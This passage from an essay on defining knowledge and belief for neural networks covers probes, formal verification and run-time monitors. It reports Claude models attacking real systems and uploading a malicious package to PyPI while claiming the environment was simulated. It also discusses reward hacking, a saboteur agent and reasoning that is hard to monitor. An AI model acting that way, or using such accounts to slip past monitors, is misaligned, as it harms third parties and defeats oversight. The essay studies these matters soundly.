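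Neither choice helps us study knowledge of facts that never vary. If the weights and the world are the same in every run, "Paris is the capital of France" is true at every point, so every agent knows it, including an untrained network and a network that always answers "Lyon". *Knowing the Model* (2016) proposes models in which an agent may fail to know something that is true in every situation it considers possible. In these models, equality of local states no longer determines what the agent knows, so the modeller must specify it another way.

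*Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies definitions from philosophy to language models. Under one definition, a model knows a fact if the fact is true and the model believes it. Belief requires high confidence in the fact relative to the alternatives. The network that answers "Lyon" would probably fail this test, but the definition depends on a notion of belief.

To make factual knowledge substantive under the clause for K_i, the modeller needs runs that begin before training and differ in both the world and the training data. For example:

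| Run | Capital of France | Capital in the training data | Trained network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| r2 | Lyon | Lyon | Lyon |
| r3 | Lyon | Paris | Paris |

This example has the same structure as the server example, with the training data in place of the light. The local state must include the weights, because the question "What is the capital of France?" is the same in all three runs. The network in r1 knows that the capital is Paris if only r1 and r2 are possible, but not if r3 is also possible and leads to the same weights as r1.

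Leaving out r3 is reasonable for the capital of France, since a great many independent sources would have to be wrong, but leaving out the corresponding run would be a mistake for a claim that appears on a single unreliable website.

With this run space, a network can still count as knowing a fact that it could never state, because even one training step on a sentence usually leaves some trace in the exact weights. This is another case of logical omniscience. The modeller must also stipulate what the weights would have been in other worlds, because nobody can retrain a large model for each one.

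### Models that took the internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly stating that its environment was a simulation. Another model ran tests and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet.

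Did these models know that the internet was real? Suppose a model's local state is the complete transcript of its session so far. The answer then depends on the run space:

- If a perfect replica of the internet is possible, the model never knows. Whatever text it receives, a replica could have produced the same text.
- If the run space contains only simulations that a tester could realistically build, the model knows as soon as it receives an output that none of them could produce.
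- If the run space contains only runs in which the prompt is accurate, the real incident is missing from it. In any run it does contain, the model knows that it is not on the real internet.

The modeller can also keep the runs in which the prompt is wrong and treat the prompt's accuracy as an assumption, as in Moses and Shoham's definition of belief. If a perfect replica is possible, the model falsely believes that the internet is simulated. If only realistic simulations are possible, the evidence can eventually contradict the assumption, and under the basic definition the model then believes everything.

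The run space with realistic simulations seems the most useful for judging whether the models had enough information to stop. Safety tests could never give a model this knowledge if every piece of evidence could come from a perfect replica.

None of these run spaces explains how the models treated the evidence. Anthropic showed each tool output from the PyPI incident to separate instances of Claude Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and these instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. That model saw each output as part of the transcript, so it had the finer local state and knew at least as much as the separate instances. The difference must come from how it used the information.

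A similar problem arises when the software compacts a long transcript by replacing it with a summary. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might between the first and second compactions, but it did so in about 40% of its answers directly after the second. A summary can't contain more information about the outside world than the transcript it summarises, so new knowledge in the sense of K_i cannot explain the change.

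Anthropic had first reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where it said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. K_i can't establish what the models believed either, because it doesn't depend on how a model weighs the evidence.

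### What makes a statement true and what counts as asserting it

The modeller also has to decide what makes each basic fact true. In the PyPI incident, 15 machines installed the malicious package. Anthropic believes that they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. Whether "the package has infected a real system" is true therefore depends on whether such machines count as real systems. Facts that can change also need a date. "The capital is Paris" can refer to when the training data was collected or to when a user asks the question.

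For the formula say_i(p), the modeller needs a rule that determines which outputs assert p. This is easy if the prompt asks for a single word, "up" or "down". It is harder in free text, where "The server is up" may be part of a story, a quotation or a list of possibilities, and many other sentences can express the same claim.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can assert anything. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing something and others can sanction it for them. They argue that a language model without further training does not meet the first requirement. Models trained to give correct answers may meet it, but they cannot be sanctioned. Such systems can still produce assertions on behalf of people. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position and treats chatbots as "proto-assertors".

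A modeller can check say_i(p) ⇒ K_i p without resolving this dispute, because the formula needs only a rule that links outputs to propositions. But the result is only as reliable as that rule. If the rule counts dialogue in a story as an assertion, a model may fail the check because a character says something the model doesn't know to be true.

Language models also usually choose each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. The same activations can therefore lead to "up" in one run and "down" in another, so the local state before the answer doesn't determine what the model asserts. Once the model has written its answer, the answer is part of the context, and the model may then count as knowing that the server is up merely because it said so, like the program that recorded its own announcements. To test whether the model knew this beforehand, the modeller should use the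 local state just before the first token of the answer.

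## Whether belief can be defined and checked over a network's states

To find out whether a neural network lies, a modeller needs a definition of belief that applies to the network's states and a program that can evaluate that definition on a network of realistic size. The knowledge operator K_i cannot serve as the definition because it measures only what information the states contain.

A small network that monitors the server shows how much the choice of definition matters. It has two activations, g and t. g is 1 if the light is green and 0 if it is red. t is 1 if a self-test finds that the sensor is stuck and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "up" if g is 1 and "down" if g is 0, and t affects nothing.

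| State | Server | g | t | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | up | 1 | 0 | "up" |
| s2 | down | 0 | 0 | "down" |
| s3 | down | 1 | 1 | "up" |

All three local states are different, so in s3 the network knows that the server is down. Yet it announces "up". This is a lie if the network believes that the server is down, and an honest mistake if it believes that the server is up. Four ways of defining belief give different verdicts:

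| Source of belief | Belief in s3 | Can beliefs be false? | Are they consistent? | Must they affect the output? | What does someone have to supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal runs from the training data | down, if s3 counts as normal | yes, if several situations share a local state | if every cell contains a normal point | no | a cut-off, and the facts behind each training example |
| procedure that reads activations | down, for the most accurate procedure | yes | not necessarily | no | the procedure |
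| behaviour | up | yes | within a single decision | yes | other situations for comparison |
| map from states to logical models | depends on the map | yes | if the map never gives an empty set | no | the map |

### Training data as the normal runs

If an agent believes whatever is true at the normal points of its cell, the training data seem a natural guide to which points are normal for a trained network. However, the data don't determine how common a situation must be to count as normal, and the choice of cut-off can change what the network believes. Suppose a simpler network has only the activation g, and its 1,000 training examples consist of 900 of s1, 98 of s2 and two of s3. If every situation in the data counts as normal, then when the light is green the network has no belief about whether the server is up. If a situation must make up at least 1% of the data, s3 is excluded and the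 network believes that the server is up.

With t included, the 1% cut-off leaves no normal point in s3's cell, so under the basic definition of belief, K_i(α ⇒ φ), the network believes every formula.

This problem comes up constantly with language models. Each prompt almost surely has its own cell, and a long new prompt is very unlikely to occur in the training data, so the modeller has to extend the idea of a normal run to prompts nobody has written before. The training data consist of text, including fiction and errors, so someone also has to specify what the world was like when each text was written.

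Even then, the definition describes what the training data support, regardless of what the network learned from them, so it would assign the same beliefs to an untrained network with the same cells.

### Procedures that read activations

A procedure that takes a network's activations and outputs "yes" or "no" for φ resembles the procedures of algorithmic knowledge, except that an outside observer runs it. The network itself may not perform the same computation.

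Researchers usually use a probe, which they train on statements they know to be true or false. For the monitoring network, a probe could output "up" when g − t is above 1/2. This probe would be right in all three situations. In s3 it would output "down", so a researcher who treated its output as the network's belief would conclude that the network was lying.

Changing t from 1 to 0 in s3 reveals the mistake, because the probe's output switches to "up" but the announcement stays the same. A cruder test could miss it. If researchers start from s1 and shift the activations in the direction that the probe reads as "down", they lower g and raise t together. The announcement then changes to "down", but only because g has changed.

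Newer procedures don't need labelled statements. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They train both models to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this tool pointed to cases where "Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated". Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers corroborated the findings with independent methods.

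The builder's choices also affect what a procedure finds. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It sorts activations into clusters, mostly ignores the clusters that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it identified intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. With different clusters or filters, the lens could still ascribe different beliefs to the same activations.

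### Belief from behaviour

Ward and colleagues define an agent's beliefs by how it would act on different observations. If a red light counts as observing that the server is down, the monitoring network believes in s3 that the server is up, because it says "up" and would have said "down" if the light were red. The belief affects the output by definition, and the network cannot believe both φ and "not φ" in a single decision. But it may say "up" while sending someone to repair the server, and those two actions would express conflicting beliefs.

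Behaviour is weaker evidence of belief in language models than in people. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that economists can elicit a person's beliefs with bets, or with payments that are highest on average if the person reports their true degree of belief. A language model cannot receive the money and may have no reason to want it.

A modeller can also look for contradictions in what agents say. Sulc and Naddour's *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which six copies of a language model, one of them a saboteur, negotiate a $50,000 budget over twelve rounds. A separate model scores how strongly each statement supports or contradicts the claim that the budget is fair. A program then learns how much the agents should trust each other, and the least trusted agent is the suspect. In the hardest scenario, the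 saboteur drifts politely while an honest agent behaves suspiciously. The program identified the saboteur in 12 of 15 trials, and a language model that read the same transcripts did so in 3 of 15.

The logic behind this program has an operator for "agent a believes φ", but its evidence comes from what the agents say. It measures whether an agent's stance is coherent, so a saboteur with a consistent story could escape detection.

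### Maps from states to logical models

Logicians can also treat a network's state as a description of possible worlds. D'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, define what a whole network believes in three steps:

1. Find the states in which the network eventually settles. For a network without loops, these are its pairs of inputs and outputs.
2. Map each of these states to a set of logical models, which are assignments of truth values to the basic facts.
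3. Combine the sets, for example by taking their union. The network believes whatever is true in all the remaining models.

One of their examples is a network with two units, A and B, that ends up alternating between both units on and both off. If each unit stands for a basic fact, the union contains two models, one with both facts true and one with both false. The network therefore believes that A is true exactly when B is. The intersection would contain no models, so the network's beliefs would be inconsistent.

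The modeller's choice of map largely determines what a network believes. In the monitoring network, the modeller could let g stand for "the server is up", and the network would then believe this in s3. If g stands for "the light is green", the same state implies no belief about the server. A modeller free to choose any map could make any network believe any consistent theory, by mapping the network's states to models of that theory.

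D'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this to the philosopher John Searle's argument that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, given a suitable mapping from the wall's physical states to the program's. Critics reply that a legitimate mapping must reflect how the parts of the system interact or explain how the system benefits from the computation. A similar condition for networks would require the encoded statements to help the network with its task. No general criterion exists yet. It is also unclear how best to encode epistemic logic, and therefore how this approach would handle a network's beliefs about what its user believes.

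### Standards for a belief representation

Since each definition leaves something for a person to choose, researchers need a way to judge the choice. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a representation inside a language model, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about questions on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives compatible answers for a statement, its negation, rephrasings of it and combinations with other statements.
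- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to output, in the way one would expect of a belief.

They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model is so capable. One could instead ask whether a belief is reasonable given the training data, but this is much harder to test. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, though they most want to know what a model believes about contested ones.

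A probe's accuracy alone is misleading. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that correctly classified more than 80% of statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

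Training probes for coherence doesn't solve the problem either. Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes to give compatible answers to a statement and its negation, without labels for which statements were true. These probes also proved fragile. Many properties other than truth are coherent in this way, and according to Herrmann and Levinstein, a probe might detect whether most Westerners believe the statement.

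Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements about cities can change when the statements contain a negation. This is weak evidence against uniformity, since better methods could still find a common pattern, such as one that spans several layers.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires intervening on it. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true and altered its activations to see whether its answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also testing the model's advice. For example, if researchers alter the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model might recommend taking a newspaper out into the rain.

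A model's advice is harder to interpret than a grammatical choice such as "is" or "are", because advice also depends on the model's goals. Accurate beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but the two kinds give different advice.

In the monitoring network, the probe g − t is always accurate but fails the test of use, because t has no effect. Activation g is wrong in s3 but controls every announcement, so it is the better candidate for a belief about the server. Researchers who pick the most accurate probe may mistake honest errors for lies.

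### The case for scepticism

Some researchers doubt that language models have anything like beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller also objected, among other things, that nothing connects the model's words to the things they refer to.

In reply to the argument about prediction, Herrmann and Levinstein say that a system's training objective doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth about many things because this helps them survive. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. The reply shows that a model could have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any existing model does. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that their standards may not be met by any representation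 researchers find. In that case, they think it would not be very useful to speak of beliefs.

The results on probes give the sceptics a stronger argument. A model that predicts text needs to represent what people are likely to write, and on settled questions this is usually the truth. A probe trained on such questions cannot distinguish a representation of the truth from a representation of what people are likely to write. An intervention may not distinguish them either, since changing the model's representation of what people say would also change its answers. The most informative test cases would be statements that are true but widely disbelieved, though researchers would need independent evidence that the model had learned the truth about them.

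### How far activation reading has come

A complete account of a network's mechanisms would be the most direct way to test whether the network uses a supposed belief, because it would show which computations depend on that belief. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for such an account. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

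One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators of an incident often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and they may no longer be able to learn this from the text it wrote.

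Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools' output can support a claim that a model believed something, but for now such a claim also needs other evidence.

### What researchers have verified

Even with a perfect definition of belief, we would still need to check it in every possible situation. Researchers have done exhaustive checks on small networks that control simulated machines. In 2020, Michael Akintunde and colleagues verified what teams of neural agents could achieve, but only for networks without memory and within a limited number of steps.

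*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers several agents whose networks carry a hidden state from one step to the next. Its method can also check claims that have no time limit. The program translates the networks and the environment into linear inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for units that can be active or inactive, and passes these to a solver. To prove that something is always true, it looks for a set of states that contains every initial state and the system can never leave.

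The table shows some of their results on a 16-core workstation, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per check.

| Task | Recurrent units per agent | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| balance a pole on a cart | 2 layers of 16 | the pole stays within a given angle forever | 5–12 s |
| balance a pole on a cart | 1 layer of 32 | the same | 41 s to over limit |
| swing up a pendulum | 10 or 20 in total | it eventually points upwards | 32 s to over limit |
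| land a spacecraft | 2 layers of 32 | its tilt is below a given angle after 10 steps | 396–553 s |

The best earlier method took between 1,392 and 2,241 seconds on the spacecraft. Hosseini and colleagues also checked teams of two and four agents whose networks had two layers of eight units each, for up to nine steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They prove that checking claims without a time limit is undecidable in general, so the program sometimes has to return "unknown".

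These formulas describe the environment, such as the angle of the pole, and contain no knowledge or belief operators. Hosseini and colleagues note that formulas could easily refer to hidden states too. A linear probe is an inequality over activations, so their method could in principle check whether a belief read by such a probe is ever false.

Checking the knowledge operator K_i would require comparing two runs that reach the same hidden state, much as Verics does for ordinary systems. If the number of steps is limited, the comparison roughly doubles the number of variables, so it seems feasible for networks of this size.

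### From dozens of units to language models

With 50,000 possible tokens at each position, a 1,000-token prompt can take 50,000^1,000 forms, or about 10^4,699. MCMAS handled web services and business processes with up to 10^12 states without difficulty.

The number of states alone doesn't rule out verification. The neural agents above have infinitely many states, and MCMAS handled far more than 10^12 states in the muddy children puzzle because the puzzle is so regular. No such shortcut is known yet for language models. The spacecraft's network has 64 recurrent units, whereas a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations for every token.

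Size is less of an obstacle to checking K_i than it may seem, because each prompt almost surely has its own cell, so a checker can find the cells without running the network. The checker does need a model of which situations could have produced the prompt, which is hard to build for reasons unrelated to the network. Checking belief read from activations or behaviour does require running the network, in principle on every prompt.

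### What the ways round give up

*Abstraction* replaces exact values with simpler descriptions that cover at least everything the system can do. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, x and y, between 0 and 1. It keeps a running total z, which starts at 0, and at each step it computes

> a = ReLU(y − x), b = ReLU(x + y), new z = ReLU(z + a − b)

A fast method called bound propagation tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. It gives a range of 0 to 1 for a and 0 to 2 for b, which would allow z to grow by 1 at every step, so it cannot rule out a total of 3 after three steps. But a is never larger than b, so z stays at 0. Any system the method shows to be safe is safe, but it fails to confirm many true claims.

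Giving up exactness by using abstraction can be worthwhile for large systems. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose outputs feed into logical rules, such as "brake if there is a red light or a car in front". Exact verification may have to try all 2^n combinations of the lowest and highest values of a network's n outputs. With abstraction, the researchers verified a safety property for two six-layer networks that process images from a car's camera.

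Abstraction suits knowledge better than belief. Extra situations never add to an agent's knowledge of ordinary facts, so an agent that asserts only what it knows in the abstract model also does so in the exact one. But extra situations can add or remove beliefs. If situations with fewer faults are more plausible, then in s3 the monitoring network believes that the server is down. If an abstraction adds a fault-free situation in which the local state is the same and the server is up, the network believes that the server is up, and its lie that the server is up becomes a truthful assertion.

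*Small surrogate models* imitate the network and are simple enough for a tool such as MCMAS to check, even for nested knowledge. But the proof applies only to the surrogate. D'Avila Garcez and Odense define fidelity as a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a network fits a set of logical statements, and only a score of 1 guarantees that the statements hold for the network. A surrogate that agrees with the network in 99.8% of cases may still be wrong in rare ones such as s3.

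*Bounded scenarios* restrict the prompts to a template. A template with 20 blanks and two options for each produces about a million prompts. At 100 prompts per second, the modeller could record the network's response to all of them in three hours and give the results to a model checker. The verdict would be exact for this template but would not cover a user who phrases the question differently.

*Statistical guarantees* come from random samples. If a network makes no false assertion in 3,000 independent samples, the modeller can be 95% confident that it makes one in less than 0.1% of cases. This limits the error rate but does not establish knowledge. If s3 occurs in 0.2% of cases, a sample of 1,000 has a 14% chance of missing it. The guarantee also no longer holds if the network's actual use differs from the sample, as it will when someone deliberately searches for prompts that make the network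 fail.

*Run-time monitors* check a network as it runs, without proving its properties in advance. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn a reward. The probes respond to an internal signal that accompanies the cheating. Showing that the model believes it is cheating would also require evidence that the signal functions as a belief when the model makes decisions.

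A monitor has access only to the current run, so it can't determine on its own what is true in other runs with the same local state. It can only apply a test that someone has prepared, and when lies are rare, even a good test can give mostly false alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a lie, and a monitor flags 99% of lies and 1% of honest answers. Then only about 1% of the flagged answers are lies.
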